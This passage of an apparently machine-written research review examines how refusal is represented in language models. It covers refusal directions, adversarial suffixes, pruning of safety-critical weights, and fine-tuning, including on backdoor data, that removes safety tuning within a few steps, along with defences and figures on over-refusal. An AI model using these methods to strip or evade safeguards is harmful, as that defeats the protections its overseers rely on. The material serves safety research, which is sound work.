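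With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3-8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked, but it no longer used such sentences to refuse, so the direction does more than control whether the model can produce certain words. The direction also seems to exist before safety tuning. In the four model families the team checked, harmful prompts activated the chat model's refusal direction in the corresponding base model, and harmless prompts did not. Tuning probably connected this existing distinction to refusal.

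Changing the wording of a prompt can also weaken the refusal signal. The team found one meaningless suffix that made Qwen-1.8B answer many harmful requests. The suffix lowered the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was one suffix on one small model, but Wolf and colleagues later saw a similar loss of signal when they split requests into unusual tokens.

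### Cones of directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. The researchers trained a vector to produce refusals when added and answers to harmful requests when removed, with a penalty if removing it changed answers to harmless requests. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing this vector lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less, on average, than removing the difference in means. Some of the damage in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from unrelated information in the difference in means.

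The team then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They described each region as a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ are perpendicular and have length one, and the weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, because a negative weight would work against refusal. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The team drew 256 directions from each cone, removed each direction in turn, and measured how many harmful requests the model then answered.

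They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, the gains stopped at four dimensions. These results are evidence against a single refusal direction, but refusal still appears narrow, since five dimensions is very few when the activations have between 1,536 and 5,120.

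Perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism. Removing one of them leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers mix their inputs. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ considered,

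$$\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mu},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\lambda},\mu\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ denotes the activations at layer $l$ after removing $\mu$ at that layer and all earlier ones. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network.

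Even under this constraint, the search found several directions whose removal worked much better than removing a random vector, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several at once worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. These results are the best evidence in the study that refusal has separate parts. The team acknowledges a weakness in this evidence, which is that they trained every vector towards the same example responses. They had also produced those examples by steering the models with the original difference in means, so the search may have favoured directions that act in similar ways.

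### A main direction with smaller ones feeding it

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety tuning against known attacks, then analysed how this had changed the activations at the position of the first generated token. One direction explained most of the change and, in the later layers, predicted well whether the model would refuse.

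Smaller, perpendicular directions responded to features of particular attacks. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and worked against the dominant direction, making refusal less likely. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play attacks, and reinforced the dominant direction. A third responded to imaginary scenarios combined with a request for an agreeable opening. When the team removed it, the model could no longer refuse one family of attacks but still refused the others. Removing the dominant direction eliminated all the refusals that the extra tuning had taught.

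Pan and colleagues suspect that a single vector fitted to harmful and harmless prompts is a blend of such features. They examined the 100 largest components of the change from tuning at each layer. The best one predicted refusal about as well as the fitted vector did, but all of them were almost perpendicular to that vector. The study covers only what extra tuning added to a model that already refused plainly harmful requests, so it would not detect any recognition of harm the model already had. The number of directions that changed also depended on the training method.

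### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories, typically from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Six categories concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests beyond the model's abilities: "unsupported" requests, such as transcribing a recording, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Two more covered incomplete questions and questions with no determinate answer. The last category came from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal. The study used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

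In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was highest for hate speech and crime (0.92) and lowest for incomplete requests and XSTest (−0.06). Sampling noise does not explain these differences, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95. Subject matter does not fully explain them either, because every category contained prompts on many subjects.

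A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions need not mean that the two kinds of refusal share a component, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations for two categories and the harmless pool were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors drawn from the harmless corner would have a cosine of exactly 0.5. Evidence for a shared component has to come from the effects of changing the activations.

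Adding any of the directions at high strength made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts. Results at lower strengths are more informative, because a model that refuses everything cannot show differences between directions. The table shows five directions at strengths where they caused similar amounts of over-refusal.

| Direction added to Gemma-2-9B | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
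|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Humanizing | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Indeterminate | 60 | 98% | 71% |

The directions from non-safety categories had to be applied at about twice the strength, but they then produced nearly the same amount of refusal for the same amount of over-refusal. One direction, for incomplete requests, did not generalise across models and had almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rate.

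The kind of refusal did change. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it was an AI and could not steal if the humanizing direction was added, and that it did not understand if the incomplete direction was added. All 25 refusals that the team classified in Gemma with the humanizing direction cited the model's own limits. The link between direction and refusal style was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where refusals often still cited harm.

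Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety prompts and tested 47 prompts per category, all of which Gemma had originally refused. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model still refused in eight of the categories.

| Prompts | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
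| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| General harm | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Safety requests from a non-compliance dataset | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Humanizing | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Most of the non-safety figures fall between roughly 30% and 50%, so those refusals seem to rely on something besides the safety direction. Only the Gemma column is a true before-and-after comparison, because the team did not select prompts that Llama and Qwen had refused. "Refusal" also covers a broad range of responses here. The automatic judge sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal, and a text model's statement that it cannot hear a recording is correct, so there is no reason why removing a safety signal should change that statement.

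Joad and colleagues also tested whether removing each category's direction reversed refusals in the other categories. In Gemma, removing a single-category direction reversed at most 14% of refusals. They report that a direction built from a mixture of categories reversed 70% to 87%, depending on the model, and interpret this as evidence of a shared core. Their more detailed results weaken this claim. A plain mixture of all the categories reversed only 35% to 46% on average. The higher figures for Gemma and Llama came from the best of five samples of short, clearly refused questions, and Qwen's came from a direction built on a single safety dataset. Two directions from that same dataset reversed 76% and 2% of refusals in Gemma. Poor transfer between categories may therefore depend as much on the choice of example prompts as on the geometry of refusal.

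### The shared core

To look for common parts more directly, the team used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were shared by all 11 categories, depending on the layer. A smaller number were specific to a few categories, such as features for requests to transcribe audio.

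This overlap is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The team steered the models with only the top ten features because lower-ranked ones added noise, so most of the 1,000 probably have little to do with refusal. The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding the average of ten features from any category mostly produced the same pattern of more refusal and more over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects. Directions rebuilt from each category's leading features also closely matched the originals, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97.

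### One control, many parts

A simple model can satisfy both the claim that refusal has one direction and the claim that it has many, though the two seem to conflict. In this model, a network has three separate features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and refuses whenever their sum exceeds 2.5. An ordinary harmful prompt has the values (1.2, 0.9, 0.9), which sum to 3.0. A more blatant one has (2, 2, 2), and a harmless one has (0.2, 0.1, 0).

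Adding 3 to any one feature makes the network refuse the harmless prompt, so each of three perpendicular directions is sufficient to cause refusal. Any mixture of them with positive weights is also sufficient, so these directions form a cone. Removing any one feature stops the network from refusing the ordinary harmful prompt, because the sum falls to 2.1 or less. For the blatant prompt, the sum is still 4 after one removal and falls below the threshold only after two, so removing several directions works better than removing one. The difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts points roughly along (1, 1, 1). Removing exactly (1, 1, 1) sets the sum to zero for every prompt, which no other single removal does.

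This also explains the strengths in the experiments of Joad and colleagues. A direction further from (1, 1, 1) can raise the sum just as much, but it must be added at greater strength. A real network is more complicated, and this simple model does not explain why different directions produce different styles of refusal, which would require the features to affect later wording too. It does show why a successful addition reveals little about how many parts a representation has, because many inputs can feed one decision and a large enough change to any of them will alter it. If a network has several such inputs, training it with the main direction removed might strengthen the others, and some defences try this.

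Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions it takes to steer refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably both induces and suppresses it, beyond which more directions add little. They tried one, two, three and five directions, extracted by three methods, on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction did almost as well as five. Several distinct directions worked about equally well, as one would expect if they all affect the same decision.

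Refusals unrelated to safety were harder to control. When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not give reliable control. The method may explain part of this difference, since the team built the safety directions from prompts and the general ones from whole responses. Qwen also began to lose coherence when three or more directions were removed. Still, the result is consistent with the residual refusals that Joad and colleagues found. The single-direction result holds best for refusals of plainly harmful requests, the case in which Arditi and colleagues first showed it.

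### A narrow direction and a shallow effect

The refusal direction and shallow safety alignment both concern the last position before the response, where the model computes the probabilities of its first token, but this overlap doesn't show that they are the same discovery. The methods used to find the direction also make the overlap more likely. Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate vectors partly by their effect on the probability of opening with a refusal token such as "I". Wollschläger and colleagues trained theirs on example responses about 30 tokens long. Such methods would find a direction that governs the opening whether or not it affected the rest of the response.

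The signal at that position depends on the kind of response the prompt asks for. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same hazardous questions in open-ended form, which it mostly refused, and in multiple-choice form, where the answer had to be a letter. The cosine between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions but under 0.04 for the multiple-choice ones, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the difference was too small and noisy to support the same conclusion.

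Yet neither finding implies the other. A model could use a single direction for refusal at every position, so that it could break off a harmful answer at the two-hundredth token. Another could use dozens of unrelated features to choose its first token and none of them afterwards, which would make its refusal shallow. The findings also differ in origin, since shallow alignment is by definition a difference between a base model and its aligned version, whereas the direction was already present in the base models that Arditi and colleagues examined.

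The existing interventions do not show how much the direction matters late in a response. Arditi and colleagues changed the activations at every position in both the prompt and the response. In their feature-based steering, Joad and colleagues added the direction during the prompt only, the response only, or both. They got much the same pattern of refusal each time, but needed more strength when they added the direction less often. Even the response-only steering included the opening words, so it did not test the later part of the response separately.

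A sharper test would combine the refusal direction with prefilling. An experimenter could force the first tokens of a harmful answer and add the direction only after them, to see whether the model can still switch to refusing. Some models keep resisting deep into a forced answer, as Llama-2 appeared to in experiments by Qi and colleagues. Removing the direction only after the forced tokens would show whether this resistance depends on it.

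## How few weights carry refusal, and how quickly further training removes it (2023 onward)

The refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations, and the model's weights produce it. Deleting a small share of those weights can remove most refusals, and so can a few steps of further training. The evidence only partly supports the idea that further training removes refusal easily because few weights carry it.

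### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that refusal depends on but other abilities do not. The two are hard to separate because a model must understand a request for help with fraud in order to refuse it. The team estimated how much each weight in Llama-2's 7B and 13B chat models contributed to refusals and to ordinary answers, then picked out the weights that mattered much more for refusals, about 3% of the total. Setting these to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests changed little.

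The team also treated each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, called ranks, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. Deleting about 2.5% of the ranks also removed most of the safeguard.

Three per cent of a seven-billion-parameter model is still about 200 million weights. The method also leaves out weights that serve both refusal and ordinary answers, so refusal may use more weights than it counts. The attack success rate came from checking responses against a list of refusal phrases, so a useless answer that contained none of them counted as a success.

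In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined how safety tuning changes a model's weights. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with an object, because harm often depends on the combination. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is harmful. Three kinds of safety tuning, including DPO, made only small changes to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. These changes pushed unsafe inputs towards the null space of the weights, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. A matrix with the single row (1, −1), for example, turns (3, 1) into 2 but (2, 2) into 0.

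Safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters, and similar clusters appeared in Llama models. Jailbreak inputs had activations close to those of safe inputs, so the change from safety tuning hardly affected them. The artificial language used a single "null" token as its refusal, so these experiments cannot show how far into a response safety tuning affects the output.

### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

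Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety tuning teaches a capable but unsafe model to choose between answering and refusing, and to use a few stock refusals. They treat the choice as a binary classification, which should need only a small part of the network. Their hypothesis is about how simple these learned behaviors are, whereas shallow safety alignment is about which part of the response is affected by tuning.

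To test this, Li and Kim compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone, the same request followed by words such as "Sorry, I can't", and the request followed by words such as "Here's how". In aligned models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal version at every layer. In unaligned models, they were closer to those for the compliant version. Li and Kim conclude that safety tuning affects the choice at each step of generation. The test doesn't establish this, because it covers only short openings, and a model about to write "Sorry" should resemble one that has just written it.

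Li and Kim then removed parts of the network to sort them into four groups: those that serve only safety, only general ability, both, or neither. Only 1.3–1.4% served safety alone. This isn't directly comparable with the 3% that Wei and colleagues found, because Li and Kim counted whole neurons and input channels instead of single weights.

The two studies differ more seriously on whether freezing these parts preserves the model's safety. Li and Kim froze 7.5% of the model's components while training it on new tasks, and report that it kept much more of its safety than with ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights helped only against minor changes to the model. One likely reason is that Li and Kim also froze the most important of the parts that serve both safety and general ability.

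Freezing the few weights critical to refusal did not stop further training from removing it, which suggests that overwriting those weights is not the only cause. Wei and colleagues suspect that further training can create new pathways around the original safeguard.

### Three training methods compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites the most extreme claim about how concentrated refusal is, another team's claim that a single neuron can be enough to bypass a model's safeguards. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested whether the training method affects how refusal is arranged inside a model. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ORPO, and reasoning-augmented SFT, which teaches a model to reason about whether a request is harmful before it responds.

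The table gives attack success on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, which mixes direct requests with role play, encodings and other attacks. The last column gives refusals of the 250 safe questions in XSTest.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
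| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO was clearly the most resistant to WildJailbreak. Plain SFT had the worst tradeoff, since it left many attacks working and produced the most over-refusal in all three models. Gemma with reasoning refused almost no safe questions, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against it.

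The training data differed somewhat between SFT and ORPO. Both versions of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from the same source of safety data. This difference may explain some of ORPO's strength and some of its over-refusal.

The team used activation patching to locate refusal, copying activations from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changed. The largest effects were in late layers for every training method, but the components responsible differed. In Llama with plain SFT, the strongest single influence was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, one MLP near the end dominated, and with ORPO the effect was spread over many MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal fairly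 evenly over the components tested, while training with reasoning made it uneven. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

The refusal directions showed a more consistent pattern. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. Learning to reason before deciding whether to refuse seems to produce a different internal mechanism for refusal, though the details vary by model.

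Nguyen and colleagues argue that in a safely aligned model, refusal should not depend on a few components, strengthening it should not damage general ability, and small local edits should be able to correct it. None of the methods they tested achieved all three. For example, adding a refusal direction at the higher of two strengths cut the SFT-trained Llama model's score on a set of MMLU questions from 35.5% to zero. The same kind of edit barely changed Gemma's scores, but editing single attention heads in Gemma did not work well.

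The first and third properties conflict almost by definition, because if refusal is spread over many components, editing one can have little effect. Results from nine trained models of similar size cannot show that the conflict is unavoidable. The team excluded online preference training, including RLHF in which the model generates new responses as it learns, because the training data would have differed between methods. Their results may therefore not apply to commercial models trained that way.

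### Refusal lost in six steps

In 2023, researchers reported that fine-tuning an aligned model on a few harmful examples could undo its safety tuning, and that even harmless examples could weaken it. Qi and colleagues later examined this token by token. Fine-tuning on a prompt $x$ and response $y$ minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. Each token has its own loss, and so its own share of the gradient, the change in weights that training calls for.

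Suppose an aligned model is trained on a harmful answer that begins with "Sure", and it gives that first token a probability of 0.001. The loss there is −ln 0.001 = 6.9. For a later token with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.1. The upward push on a token's logit is one minus its probability, so it is 0.999 for "Sure" and 0.1 for the later token. The push is largest at the opening of a harmful answer because that is where a safety-tuned model gives the training tokens the lowest probability.

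When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The output distribution also moved furthest from the original aligned model's at the first tokens. The rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A model whose safety tuning also affected later tokens would presumably show high losses there too, and fine-tuning would have more to undo.

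### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

Qi and colleagues also saw large gradients at the first tokens when they trained the model on harmless tasks. Aligned models often begin ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while each answer in a dataset of database queries begins with the query itself. The model assigns high probability to the stock phrase and little to the query, so the loss on the first tokens is high. They suggest that the resulting large updates also disturb the refusal prefixes, which occupy the same opening positions.

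Harmful output neared its final rate within ten training steps. On the database task, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% after more than 600. On a dialogue-summary task, it was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% by the end.

Better evidence comes from a control in which the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up cut the final rate from 15.4% to 3.3% on database queries and from 23.4% to 3.8% on summaries, without hurting performance on either task. So most of the damage came from large early updates rather than from what the tasks taught. With the 100 harmful examples, the warm-up made almost no difference (89.4% against 88.9%).

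Further training can weaken refusal far more in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they first gave the model extra safety tuning on 256 examples, attack success rose from 0% to 85.7%. With about 10,000 safety examples, it still reached 59.6%.

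One common explanation is that a few of the harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. Choosing examples that do this less can reduce the damage but does not prevent it. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples that did it least, attack success still exceeded 52% in every version of the model, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With one of the two selection methods, attack success on the version with the most safety tuning was higher for the chosen examples than for random ones.

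Along with losing refusal, the model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, which suggests that the training damaged the whole network. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, kept attack success at 2.4% and the MMLU score at 68.2%, but attack success rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples.

### Holding the first tokens in place

If changes to the first tokens cause the loss of refusal, preventing those changes should preserve it. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective to do this. They start from reinforcement learning with a separate KL penalty at each token position, weighted by $\beta_t$, that discourages departures from the aligned model. The best model for such an objective has the same form as the RLHF solution given earlier:

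$$\pi^*(z\mid x,y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})\; e^{V(z)/\beta_t}}{Z}$$

Here $z$ is a possible next token, $V(z)$ is the value of choosing it, and $Z$ plays the same role as before. Solving for the value gives

$$V(z) = \beta_t \log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})} + \beta_t\log Z$$

Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no comparisons, but whoever supplies them presumably prefers each training token to what the aligned model would have written. The Bradley–Terry model turns that preference into a probability, $\sigma$ of the difference between the value of the training token and the average value of the aligned model's own choices. The $Z$ terms cancel in the subtraction. What remains is $\beta_t$ times the log ratio for the training token, plus a KL term that cannot be negative. Dropping that term leaves a simpler loss that is never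 smaller than the original:

$$\ell_t = -\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The factor $2/\beta_t$ makes the first gradient equal to that of standard training. If $\rho$ is the ratio inside the logarithm, the gradient at any later point is the standard one multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho^{\,\beta_t}}$$

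At the start of training, $\rho$ is 1, so $w_t$ is 1. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.1, so that $\rho$ is 100. With $\beta_t$ = 0.1, the weight is still 0.77 and training continues almost as usual. With $\beta_t$ = 2, the weight is 0.0002 and training almost stops raising the probability of "Sure". As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the objective becomes standard fine-tuning.

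Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The "obedient identity" data train the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient, and the backdoor data train it to give harmful answers only when a trigger phrase is present. Task scores measure accuracy in mathematics and overlap with reference answers in the other tasks.

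| Fine-tuning data | Harmful output, standard | Harmful output, constrained | Task score, standard | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | | |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

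The constraint's main drawback was in mathematics. Standard training raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, and the constraint reduced that gain by about a quarter. Gemma-7B had similar protection and no loss in mathematics.

A constraint that was strong only on the first five tokens gave most of the protection while still letting the model learn. With $\beta_t$ = 0.1 at every position, the model trained on the harmful examples produced harmful output 86.2% of the time. With $\beta_t$ = 2 at every position, the rate was 0.5%, but accuracy in mathematics fell to 2.1%. This comparison is some of the best causal evidence that changes to the opening tokens drive the loss of refusal.

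The result also depends on the warm-up, because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change. Without the warm-up, the rate was 29.1% after training on harmful examples and 69.6% after training on the obedient-identity data. The tests used only prompts, so they do not show what the constrained model would write after a forced opening. The method suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service, since anyone who holds the weights can use the standard loss instead.

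### A geometric explanation

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, look for the cause in the space of weights. They measure safety by the log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses. After a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix, $F$, measures how strongly the model's predictions on safety prompts respond to a change in the weights in each direction. If only a few directions are sensitive, a random change to billions of weights should have almost no component in those directions, and training on mathematics would then be harmless.

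Training follows a curved path, however. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, and its safety depends only on $b$, falling by $\lambda b^2/2$. Let the loss on a new task be $-a - c\,ab$. At first, the task's gradient changes only $a$. But as $a$ grows, so does the slope along $b$, and $b$ changes at the rate $ca$. Early in training, $a$ is about equal to the time $t$, so $b$ is about $ct^2/2$ and safety falls by about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$. Doubling the length of training during this period therefore multiplies the fall in safety by about 16.

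Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. The early damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time under three conditions: safety is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, the new task's gradient does not overlap with those directions at first, and the curvature of the task's loss bends the training path towards them. The damage, which they call inevitable, is inevitable only when these conditions hold. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows with the square of training time.

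Their experiments tested part of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. As predicted, sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. An overlap score, which applies the formula above to the weight changes made by fine-tuning, mostly separated the damaging datasets from the others when all the weights were trained. It missed one damaging set of Alpaca examples and showed no clear pattern for LoRA. The score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can flag a model before safety testing but not before training. The team did not measure how damage grew over time or estimate the curvature term, which would have taken too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

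The token-level results do not fit the theory well. In Llama-2, most of the damage from harmless data came within ten steps, and a gentler start prevented most of it even though the rest of the training went ahead. A gradual turn towards sensitive directions would not obviously produce that pattern. The gradient may overlap with those directions from the first step, because ordinary answers and refusals compete for the same opening positions. But Guo and colleagues also found damage with low-conflict examples, as one would expect if avoiding an initial overlap is not enough to prevent it.

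Guo and colleagues also measured the Fisher matrix and found sensitivity concentrated in a few directions. But extra safety tuning made Llama-3.1-8B about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment sits in a sharply curved region. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in the final layer's MLP rose 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last steps that turn a recognised harm into a refusal.

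These numbers may have a simpler explanation. The matrix was computed from the gradients of refusal responses, which are small whenever a model already gives refusals a probability near 1. Low sensitivity may just mean that the model gave refusals a high probability, and the later rise may just mean that this probability had fallen.

Their causal test copied the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and agreeable tokens. This result also does little to locate the change, because only the conversion into logits comes after that layer, and the copy would restore nearly all of the gap wherever the change had begun.

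### Narrow refusals and quick reversals

A third account, by Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, connects weight updates to the distribution of a model's responses. They define an alignment score $S$ as the probability that the model writes a safe response. Let $p_l$ be the probability that the response will end up safe, given the tokens before position $l$. For a small change $\Delta z_l$ in the logits, the score changes by about

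$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}\sum_l p_l(1-p_l)\,\big(\tilde\pi_l^{+}-\tilde\pi_l^{-}\big)^{\top}\Delta z_l$$

where $\tilde\pi_l^{+}$ and $\tilde\pi_l^{-}$ are the next-token distributions among responses that end up safe and unsafe.

Huang and colleagues link this to shallow alignment by noting that early prefixes are individually more probable than long ones. That cannot be the whole reason, because there are also many more long prefixes, and the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length sum to one. The factor $p_l(1-p_l)$ explains more. It is 0.25 when safe and unsafe responses are equally likely, but only about 0.01 once the opening has made a safe response 99% likely, so changes to later tokens then have little effect on the score.

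Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training tokens and lowers the probability of whatever else the model currently predicts. The second effect produces what the team calls a rebound force, which pushes a safe model back towards unsafe responses. In the simplest case, the strength of this force depends on the sum of the squared probabilities in $\tilde\pi_l^{+}$. The sum is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely, which makes the force a tenth as strong. The uniform refusal prefixes of aligned models should therefore make refusal easier to reverse.

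To test this, the team safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on refusals that ranged from one fixed template to many styles. The models trained on more varied refusals became safer and, compared at the same level of safety, lost it more slowly during later training, even when that training used harmless Alpaca data. The forces are too complex to measure in a language model, so the experiments check only the direction of the predictions. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

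Refusal can be restored as quickly as it is removed. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with ten safety examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, they did so with 50. Without any retraining, starting the responses with a refusal prefix cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the model still represents harm internally, but untuned base models also tend to continue a refusal that has already begun.

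Huang and colleagues found that earlier training leaves a trace even when behaviour has returned to its starting point. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the safety score was back near its original level, and then repeated the safety tuning. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned. Models that had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training data, and then lost it through training on good responses, likewise needed only a few steps of the original data to misbehave again.

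## Models that register harm and still comply (2025 onward)

Further training or an unusual prompt can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, even when its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. To refuse, a model has to register the harm and then turn that signal into a refusal. Since 2025, researchers have measured these steps separately, and in many of the failures they examined, the model registered the harm but did not refuse.

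### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the chat-template tokens that follow a request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also examined the last token of the request. The model has processed the whole request by that token, so the activations at both positions could encode whether the request is harmful.

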